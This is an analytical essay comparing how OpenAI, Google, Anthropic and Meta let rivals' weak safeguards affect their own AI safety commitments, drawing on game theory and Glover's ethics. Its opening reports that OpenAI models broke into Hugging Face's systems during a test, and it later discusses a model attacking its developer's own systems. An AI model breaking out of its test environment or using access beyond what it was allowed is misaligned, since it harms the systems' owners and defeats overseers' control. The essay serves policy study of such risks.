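On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced it would change the Preparedness Framework. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Separately, early evidence suggested Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023.

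OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The post does not mention section 4.3 or what OpenAI would do if a rival released a similar model without protection.

The reasons for the rewrite give a small hint about the clause's future. OpenAI was mainly worried about what its models might do during training and testing. Marginal-risk reasoning is of little use against that danger, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make an OpenAI model less likely to break out of its test environment. But Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also told reporters the company had to prepare for similar development elsewhere. That concern about other developers could lead OpenAI to keep the clause, tighten it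 or replace it with something broader.

OpenAI kept using its existing framework after the announcement. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, but on 1 September 2026 it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI justified the planned release by its own safeguards and compared them with those of its previous model. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not cite weak safeguards at other companies as a reason to accept weaker safeguards for Astra.

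OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offers initial guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and says the company is still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It does not seem to have issued a new edition of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so section 4.3 is probably still in force. The company has also begun to ask for joint solutions, calling in October for "collective action among frontier labs" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

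### OpenAI's rules beside Google's

Google makes one comparison when it judges security and another when it judges safeguards against misuse, rather than covering careless rivals in a single clause. Both comparisons differ from OpenAI's rules. The Google columns describe version 3.1.

| | OpenAI, section 4.3 | OpenAI, section 4.2 | Google, security | Google, safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
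| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other companies have deployed models that cross a threshold | Similar models exist | Similar public models exist |
| Evidence about the rival | Rigorous confirmation | A review of those deployments and public evidence of their safeguards | No stated standard | No stated standard |
| Minimum level | More protective than the rival | None relative to the rival | "Match or exceed" is one way to be adequate | None, though Google's example has better safeguards than the rival |
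| Limit on risk | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk | None stated for matching | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement, with information to support the claim of better protection | No specific notice, but OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases | No promise to disclose the comparison | No promise to disclose the comparison |
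| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse the decision | Same as section 4.3 | An unnamed internal governance function | An unnamed internal governance function |
| Scope | Safeguards in the area where the rival was careless | Safeguards for the proposed deployment | Models at misuse, AI research and tracked levels | Models at misuse levels and the tracked level for CBRN weapons |

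OpenAI treats a reduction under section 4.3 as an exception that it must explain publicly. Google treats a comparison with rivals as a normal part of deciding whether protection is adequate. OpenAI does the same in section 4.2, so its practice may be much closer to Google's than section 4.3 alone suggests.

### A worked case: a rival releases a poorly protected hacking model

Suppose a rival releases a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. The model refuses blunt requests for attack code, but users can get around the refusals with simple rewording. The rival does not check who its customers are, and it protects the model's weights only at RAND's security level 1, which is enough to stop amateurs.

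In a hypothetical case, OpenAI and Google each have an unreleased model of about the same ability, and both models reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity and Google's cyber CCL. The companies define these thresholds differently, so a real model could reach one without the other.

*OpenAI.* Without the rival's release, OpenAI would need strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before an external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In this hypothetical case, OpenAI planned to give the strongest hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it had verified, and now wants to drop that check.

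Under section 4.3, OpenAI's staff would first test the rival's model to confirm that it is as capable and as poorly protected as it seems. They would then have to judge whether dropping the identity check meaningfully increases overall risk. If the rival's model is just as good and just as easy to obtain, they might conclude that it does not. OpenAI would announce the change and would have to keep its remaining refusals and monitoring stronger than the rival's. It could not reduce its security to level 1, because that would only match the rival's protection.

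The safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour are in the same capability area, so the wording lets OpenAI lower those as well. The condition about overall risk should prevent this. A rival's customers may be able to attack the same targets as OpenAI's customers, but the rival's release doesn't create the danger of an OpenAI model attacking OpenAI's own systems, so that danger would add to the overall risk.

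If OpenAI used section 4.2 instead, the Safety Advisory Group could treat the rival's model as part of the baseline and find the reduced safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would then publish its usual account of the release without having to announce that it had reduced the safeguards.

Google recommends security level 2+ for this model. It may adjust the recommendation because a similar public model has weaker security, or judge its own security adequate because it matches the rival's. The text would therefore allow Google to accept level 1, which OpenAI could not do under section 4.3. Google might well keep stronger security for other reasons, such as the commercial value of its weights, but the matching rule does not require it.

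To release the model, Google would also have to make a safety case for its safeguards against misuse, and the rival's weak safeguards would be one factor supporting that case. Google could drop an identity check if the governance function accepted the remaining risk. It has not promised to tell the public if a rival's model influenced the decision.

#### If the rival improves its safeguards or gives the weights away

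OpenAI says that it will "keep" its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which implies a continuing duty. If the rival later improves its safeguards to match OpenAI's, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own again. Google may revise its safety case after release in response to incidents, but its matching rule does not cover cases where the model it matched later becomes better protected.

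If the rival instead publishes its weights for anyone to download, nobody needs to steal them, so there is no security to compare, and users can remove the refusal training. Almost any protection would then exceed the rival's, so "more protective" and "match or exceed" require nearly the same thing. The remaining restraint on OpenAI is the condition that it judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. That condition is harder for outsiders to check than a comparison of safeguards, but it matters far more in this case.

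The rival might also choose not to release its dangerous model. Because the rival has developed the system, OpenAI could in theory still invoke section 4.3, but it would struggle to show that an unreleased model gives outside attackers the same help as a public one. Section 4.2 would not apply without a deployment. Google's misuse comparison would not apply either, because it concerns publicly available models.

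### Anthropic's move from an exception to separate lists

In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted that it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This applied only if the other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

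The note resembled OpenAI's section 4.3 in its trigger and reasoning, but Anthropic made different commitments. It said it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work to persuade the American government to regulate that risk. Anthropic wanted governments to fix the situation that had led it to lower its safeguards. It did not adopt OpenAI's condition of remaining more protective than the careless company, which limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can fall.

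In the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Readers of Google's framework have to work out this distinction themselves, because Google presents its recommended security levels both as minimums for the field and as one way to meet its own criterion.

Separate lists for the company and the industry make a company's promises easier to check. They also reduce its need for an exception based on what rivals do, because it has not promised to carry out the industry measures alone. But a company could stop relying on such an exception and still do less than before by moving the expensive safeguards from its own list to the industry's. A better way to judge Anthropic's approach is to look at which measures remain on the list it says it will follow alone.

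### Meta's comparisons with other models

Meta compares its models with others from the start of development. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its Frontier AI Framework, describes choosing a "reference class" of comparable models, both Meta's own and those available elsewhere. Meta tests these models, uses them to anticipate risks and suitable safeguards, and includes the results in the reports it publishes about its releases.

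When deciding whether to deploy a model, Meta also considers tests of other companies' relevant models, and reported incidents involving them, to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. This evidence can make Meta more cautious or less. If criminals have used a similar model in a serious attack, Meta has reason to take the danger more seriously, but the attack also shows that criminals already have an alternative to Meta's model.

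Meta's rules for accepting this risk make no exception for a rival's weak safeguards. Meta rates a model as High risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of its defined catastrophic scenarios. It may deploy a model rated High, or Critical, the top category, only after safeguards have reduced the risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower.

A rival's model might still affect which category applies. One ground for a Critical rating is that deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. If another public model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own does not do so uniquely. But a model that substantially contributes to the scenario would still be High risk and need safeguards before release. At an earlier step, Meta decides whether a harm is new enough for the framework to cover by asking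 whether people could already cause it without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's AI release cannot disqualify a harm on that ground.

For biological risks, Meta gives an example of a minimum that does not depend on what rivals do. On a test called BioTIER, which includes information that could support the development of biological weapons, Meta wants a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta calls the example illustrative and may change its tests, and a model could meet the 40% minimum while still giving many harmful answers. But neither number would fall if a rival did worse, whereas Google's matching rule and OpenAI's section 4.3 both set their minimum by reference to someone else.

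## The case that the language is an escape hatch

Critics of rules like Google's object that a safety promise with an exception for careless rivals fails when it is most needed. The most detailed criticism is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Google had thanked GovAI, a research organisation, for its input on version 2.0 of the framework. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote the brief, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. By their account, Google introduced this idea into its framework when it added the adoption condition. They argued that nobody should accept the practice as a standard without much more analysis and public discussion.

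### A promise that lapses when it becomes expensive

Google would guard its model weights even without a safety framework, because they are worth a great deal of money. A published commitment adds something only where the company would otherwise be tempted to do less, and that temptation grows with the cost of the safeguard.

How much a safeguard sets a company back depends largely on whether its competitors adopt it too. Suppose level 4 security slows a company's research by a tenth. The company keeps its place if every rival accepts the same delay, but if none does, it steadily loses ground, and perhaps customers and staff. The adoption condition would let Google back out if its rivals didn't adopt the safeguards, which is when keeping its word would set it back most.

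Google's stated reason was that its protection achieves less in that situation, not that it costs more. Williams and colleagues note that no company's framework mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason for making these comparisons. But a company saves money by matching lax rivals whatever its motive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it concluded its safeguards were useless or because it found them expensive.

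### An excuse that was always available

By September 2024, only four companies had published safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Google published the adoption condition five months later. Even Williams and colleagues' October 2025 list of thirteen organisations lacks Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which had both promised in Seoul to publish a framework. On a strict reading, Google could have invoked the condition at any time between publishing and deleting it.

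Some developer will probably always lag in adopting safeguards. New companies keep entering the field, and one that has just caught up in capabilities has had little time to build strong security. Even if every developer published a similar protocol, some would follow theirs less faithfully than others.

Google might answer that it never meant every developer, but it did not say whether "relevant organizations" covered only the few companies with models as capable as its own or anyone who might soon build one. Under the first reading, the condition would have been harder to invoke, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks. Under the second, a single start-up could have released Google from its protocols.

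The word "similar" is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI and Google base their rules on different thresholds, so somebody has to decide whether the two sets offer equal protection.

Google itself would have decided whether the rest of the field had done enough. In version 2.0, it named three internal councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but it did not assign this decision to any of them or promise to announce it.

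The current edition does not make it much easier for outsiders to check whether Google follows the framework. Google now reviews its adherence to the framework at least once a year, but it sends the result to internal bodies and does not promise to publish it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree.

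### The difficulty of judging a rival

Before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. It must then show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies could make mistakes at every step.

Companies struggle to measure what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on public test results and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because developers keep some of them secret for good reason, and an outsider testing a public model will not discover every precaution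 its developer took before release.

The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of chatbots that offer bad medical advice or assist suicide attempts. These harms probably increase with the number of users, so a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so will harm more people. This example is a weak objection to Google's framework, which covers only harm on a much larger scale. Their example of someone combining two models with slightly different strengths applies more directly, because that person might do more damage than either model would allow alone. In that case, a rival's release would make Google's safeguards more important.

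A company eager to release a model has a motive to believe that its rival's model is powerful and poorly protected, because both beliefs reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. Underestimating the rival's model or overestimating its safeguards costs the company money but endangers no one, so the company has a strong incentive to find and correct those mistakes.

### How comparison can ratchet downwards

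Google's matching rule lets it count its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. If every company followed such a rule and knew exactly how strong the others' security was, they could all lower their security to the level of the weakest company's, but no lower.

Honest mistakes could weaken security further, even if neither company knowingly does worse than its competitor. Suppose two companies each start with security of strength 100, on an invented scale, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first company estimates the second's security at 90 and reduces its own to match. The second then estimates the first's at 81 and does the same, after which the first reduces its own to about 73.

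Williams and colleagues expect that standards could erode suddenly, if a single defector leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or slowly, if small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed. The first company to lower its safeguards might do so for reasons unrelated to competition. Under its 2025 framework, Meta weighed the benefits of a release as well as the risks, so it might have accepted lighter safeguards for a model it considered especially useful. Companies that used Meta's model as their baseline could then have lowered their own safeguards even if their models offered no such benefit.

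*Marginal Risk is BS*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, explains how the slow version would work. A company can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, though no company has done anything that looks dramatic. Google is exposed to this problem because it judges the increase in harm from each proposed deployment and sets no limit on the combined increase from a series of them.

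A reader of the essay offered an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two developers, so each of the three could truthfully say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points. If all three stopped, the whole 89% would disappear. The reader meant to correct the essay, which had assumed that each developer's share would be much larger. But the example strengthens the case against letting each company judge only its own addition, because no single developer in it is responsible for most of the danger.

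Companies can also widen the exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, Anthropic had replaced this with its broader exception for cases where other developers lack equivalent safeguards.

Safety standards will not necessarily fall. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a careful company may be better prepared for future regulation. Comparison can also raise standards. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. Google could similarly apply its matching rule to the best-protected rival, but it has not committed to that.

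### Whether the condition fits the Seoul pledge

When the deadline came for the Seoul signatories to publish their frameworks, Google DeepMind's current edition was Version 2.0, which included an adoption condition that the Seoul pledge does not contain.

Whether the two conflict depends on how Google would have used its exception. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Google would have broken that promise if it had decided that its rivals were doing too little, dropped a safeguard it needed to stay below a threshold, and released the model. If it had instead stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities, it could not have known whether it was keeping the promise.

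Google had a legitimate way out. It could have published a revised threshold that counted only the risk it added to what rivals' models already posed. The adoption condition would have let it act without publishing anything, which would have been hard to reconcile with the pledge's aims. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* reports that these include holding companies accountable for developing AI safely and making them appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

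Google would have broken the pledge if it had acted on its statement that adoption "may depend" on others by exceeding a threshold without first publishing a revision. Making the statement did not in itself break the pledge.

The pledge leaves room for thresholds that take rivals' models into account, which makes the peer-comparison tests that followed easier to defend. This is partly a weakness of the pledge, because a company can satisfy its wording with a threshold that becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous.

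### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Critics of marginal risk also object on moral grounds that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. *Marginal Risk is BS* imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that a second laboratory is just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

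These examples are persuasive partly because each laboratory or airline adds its own danger. Two such laboratories cause almost twice as many pandemics as one, and an airline's own crashes kill people who would otherwise have lived. Google's argument is about cases where another source adds little danger, because an attacker who can already use one dangerous model gains little from a second. Williams and colleagues mention a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict outside regulation.

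The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this harder case in a 1975 paper. Its authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover immediately worries that this excuse would justify almost anything, since there will always be another applicant for the post of hired killer or concentration camp guard.

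Even so, Glover finds the excuse hard to refute. He is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their results. Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a consequentialist can condemn an act only when it makes a difference. According to Pomona College's summary for students, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover holds that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He tries to show that acts excused this way usually do make a difference, which people overlook.

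#### Small harms that add up

In one of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager, which adds up to one lunch.

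A developer that treats every increase in risk too small to measure as zero makes the bandits' mistake. But Glover does not assign every small contribution a share of the outcome. When a candidate wins an election by a thousand votes, one more vote does not change who wins, and it has no small share of the victory.

If a criminal group needs only one stolen model and can already take a rival's, a second poorly protected model of the same kind may change nothing, like the extra vote. But if each additional model attracts new attackers or suits a slightly different attack, the harm grows bit by bit, as with the beans, and every developer is responsible for a share. A company that cites marginal risk therefore has to show that its model is like the extra vote, and pointing to a rival's weak safeguards isn't enough to show that.

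#### The effect on everyone else

Glover also considers the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses it may make the field slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, these effects might be too weak to outweigh the salary. They matter far more for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, because people would notice his refusal. Google is one of the best-known AI developers, so its position is closer to Russell's.

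Glover considers what he calls spirals the most neglected side effects. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, which leads others to sell. A company that cites its rivals' weak safeguards may start a similar spiral, because the next company can cite its weaker safeguards too. Google's lists of factors for judging deployment safeguards do not include the possible effect of its decision on other developers. The lists are only examples, but by Glover's reasoning the omission could make a release look safer than it is.

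Glover thinks some spirals correct themselves. If many supporters of a party stop voting because their votes seem pointless, the result becomes closer and each vote matters more. Peer comparison lacks this correction. As more companies relax their safeguards, the case for any one company keeping its own looks weaker, so the decline speeds up.

Glover's argument does not require Google to keep every safeguard regardless of what others do. He rejects the question "what if everyone did that?" because ignoring how others will actually behave can be disastrous. A country that disarms alone, for example, might be destroyed. He is also suspicious of people who avoid doing wrong themselves when someone else suffers as a result. If an expensive safeguard protected nobody, even indirectly, Glover would see little reason to keep it. But he gives the critics a longer list of effects that Google would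 have to rule out before dropping a safeguard.

### What Google's defenders can reply

The adoption condition was in force for less than eight months, and Google has not restored it. A critic who quotes version 2.0 as current policy is mistaken.

Google also never presented that edition as a binding promise. It called the framework "exploratory and based on early research" and described its security levels as recommendations. A company that openly hedges a voluntary plan has not deceived anyone by keeping its options open. But if the framework committed Google to nothing, the public had little reason to rely on it. This defence also fits the newer editions less well. Google no longer describes the whole framework as exploratory, and emerging laws build such documents into companies' reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

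A better defence is that Google was candid. Any company can abandon a voluntary policy when competition becomes fierce, and most would prefer not to say so in advance. By stating the condition, Google usefully warned governments that they could not count on its safeguards if other developers did nothing. Deleting the sentence did not necessarily make Google's conduct less dependent on its rivals. But Google did not promise to tell anyone if it relied on the condition, which is what outsiders would need to know.

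### Whether Google narrowed the exit or moved it

One can read version 3.0 as a real concession. Google's testing and its reports to governments no longer depend on what other companies do, and Google considers rivals mainly when judging whether its own protection is adequate. Williams and colleagues treat the deletion as a reduction, writing that version 3.0 "still makes some reference to the concept".

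On a less generous reading, Google turned an exception into a rule. Under version 2.0, if Google had weakened its security because rivals did too little, it would have departed from its own protocols and needed the condition about industry-wide adoption to excuse that. Under version 3.0, matching the security of similar models is one way to meet the protocols. Google could therefore weaken its security to match rivals without needing an excuse, and a review of its adherence to the framework would find no violation.

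Each reading is right about different measures. Google narrowed the escape hatch for testing, reporting and the supervision of models that can automate AI research. For security, it moved the escape hatch into the ordinary criteria, where using it attracts less attention. The critics' argument about cost is also strongest for security, because level 4 is expensive. Google could answer much of the criticism and still compare itself with rivals if it set a level below which matching a rival never counts, and disclosed each time it relied on a match.

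## The case from collective action

Google's critics see its statements about other developers as an excuse for not keeping a promise. Its defenders can answer that the statements describe a real collective-action problem, in which a company may achieve little by protecting its models alone but may persuade others to act by promising to do so if they do.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has held this view for some time. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) quoted him as saying that rules for AI had to be international, because nations would otherwise compete. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said he thought so, but added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be "no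 use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He probably wouldn't ask for rules that bind his own company if he only wanted an excuse, although asking commits him to little until somebody enacts them.

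### Why public goods run short

As Google points out, the safety of frontier AI is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If AI developers prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, everyone benefits, including the shareholders of a company that spent nothing on prevention.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a shared interest in a collective good is not enough to make a group provide it. Each member weighs the full cost of its contribution against only its own share of the benefit, and it benefits from what others provide whether or not it contributes.

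Suppose there are four developers. Each one that adopts a safeguard loses 3 units but makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 units to each of the four. If all adopt it, each gains 8 and loses 3, for a net gain of 5. A developer that drops out still gains 6 from the other three and avoids the loss of 3. All four can reason this way, so none adopts the safeguard and each ends up with 0. This calculation leaves out the general public, which has the most to lose from a disaster.

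Olson expected the problem to be worse in larger groups, so the small number of frontier developers is encouraging. One member may also value the good enough to pay for it alone. If Google got 4 units of benefit from its own safeguard, it would spend the 3 units whatever the others did. Google is roughly in this position with ordinary security, because its model weights are valuable. The argument from collective action applies better to measures that cost a company more than it gets back, which may include level 4 security.

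In this example, each company's safeguard helps a little by itself, but Google's effectiveness claim, taken literally, is that some safeguards help only if everybody adopts them. That makes the collective action problem easier in one respect. Suppose the safeguard is worth 8 units to each developer if all four adopt it, and nothing otherwise. A developer that drops out would lose 8 units to save 3, so a developer that trusts the others to adopt the safeguard has no reason to drop out. The remaining risk is that a developer gives up 3 units and gets nothing because another developer did not adopt the safeguard.

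### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists have a standard model for each of these situations. In both tables below, developers A and B each decide whether to adopt level 4 security without knowing what the other will do. The scores are invented. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first.

*The prisoner's dilemma*

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
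| A does not adopt | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts, A gets 4 by holding out and 3 by adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets 1 by holding out and 0 by adopting. A does better by holding out in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hold out and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had adopted.

*The assurance game*

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
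| A does not adopt | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is that a developer that holds out while the other adopts now gets 2 instead of 4. This could happen if the risk of someone stealing its dangerous model outweighed the benefit of moving faster. Each developer now does best by doing the same as the other, so either both adopt or neither does, depending on what they expect from each other.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out how confident a company has to be before cooperation pays. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company's score is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone holds out, and *d* if neither cooperates. It should cooperate when

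*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the assurance game above, this becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is true whenever *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, it becomes 3*p* > 3*p* + 1, which is never true, so no amount of trust makes adoption worthwhile.

Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, used the formula to identify five things that encourage cooperation: greater trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. For example, if customers rewarded a lone adopter enough to raise its score from 0 to 0.5, the confidence required in the assurance game would fall from a half to a third.

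Companies could cooperate in this sense, by all maintaining the same level of security, and still compete for customers and research talent.

### When "I will if you will" works

If A and B face the prisoner's dilemma only once, and A promises to adopt level 4 security if B does, B has no reason to believe the promise. Once B has adopted, A gets 4 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it. B can foresee this, so it does not adopt. A contract could help by imposing a penalty of 2 for breaking the promise, which would reduce A's payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. If the same penalty applied to B, they would be playing the assurance game.

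In the assurance game, A's promise to follow B works without a contract. Once B has adopted, A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it, so B can expect A to follow. The promise also means A never has to adopt alone. But if both companies promise only to follow, neither will move, so one of them has to go first or both have to agree on a date.

Repetition can make conditional promises useful even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers face the choice every year, and each adopts until the other fails to. A developer that cheats gains 1 point that year, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 points in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If each year is followed by another with probability *q*, the expected number of later years is *q*/(1 − *q*). Cheating brings no expected net gain if 2*q*/(1 − *q*) is at least 1, which is true when *q* is at least one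 third.

This assumes that B notices A's cheating within the year. If B takes another year to notice, A gains its extra point twice before B retaliates, and *q* must be at least about 0.58. Both companies must therefore expect a longer relationship when it is harder to see what a rival is doing.

Askell and colleagues consider one-shot games too pessimistic a model, since a real race would involve many interactions. But they point out that if AI progresses very rapidly, even without giving any one company a profound advantage, responsible development may be more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the brain's cognitive abilities, is probably only a few years away. If he is right, and the first company to build it gains a lasting lead, the threat of retaliation will soon be a much weaker deterrent.

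### Which game AI developers are playing

Hassabis's answer at Davos, that he would join a pause if everybody else did, might suggest that Google is in an assurance game. The journalist Robert Wright, whom New Savanna quotes, objected that this is easy to say when no one expects the others to agree. The answer also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer a joint pause to a race because each gets 3 instead of 1. To tell the games apart, one would have to know whether Google would keep to the pause once its rivals had paused.

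Other leaders have since expressed similar wishes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026) listed competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance as obstacles to a slowdown. The leaders' statements are good evidence that their companies would rather not race, but they don't establish that each company would pass up a chance to get ahead.

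The appeal of that chance depends on the value of being first, which is uncertain. Askell and colleagues note that a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in some markets this is worth more than a head start. They also suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation and liability make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The scores in the tables can therefore change. For example, a government could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by fining insecure developers.

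#### A model of a race without promises

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can't make agreements. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then builds a successful AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

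A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

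*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if two teams halve their enmity (*e*), both choose full safety and the risk disappears, so racing doesn't always lead to disaster, even without an agreement. The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and recommends considering agreements where the race is especially dangerous.

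Their most surprising result is that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. If both teams in the example know how capable each of them is, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how small its lead is and takes only as much care as that lead allows. This complicates building trust, because a company may want to prove to its rivals that its model is secure without revealing how powerful the model is.

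The model gives Google's argument some theoretical support, because teams that would all prefer a safer race can still choose dangerously low levels of safety. But its percentages depend on invented inputs and a race with a definite finish, so they can't be used to estimate the real risk.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

A careful company that slows down may also lose influence over everyone else. In the February 2025 interview with Semafor, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, said that a company at the forefront of capabilities also has to be at the forefront of safety. Defenders of conditional safeguards often rely on the reverse claim, that a company can lead on safety only if it keeps up in capabilities.

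Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet.

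The racing model illustrates the worry. In its example with two teams, chance decides how capable each one is. If one team takes every precaution while the other keeps its safety at one half, the careful team wins only one race in eight. The probability of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team still usually builds the AI.

Some evidence suggests that one developer's example can influence the rest of the field. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic committed before its rivals did, so its example is a reason to go first rather than wait for others, as the adoption condition encouraged developers to do.

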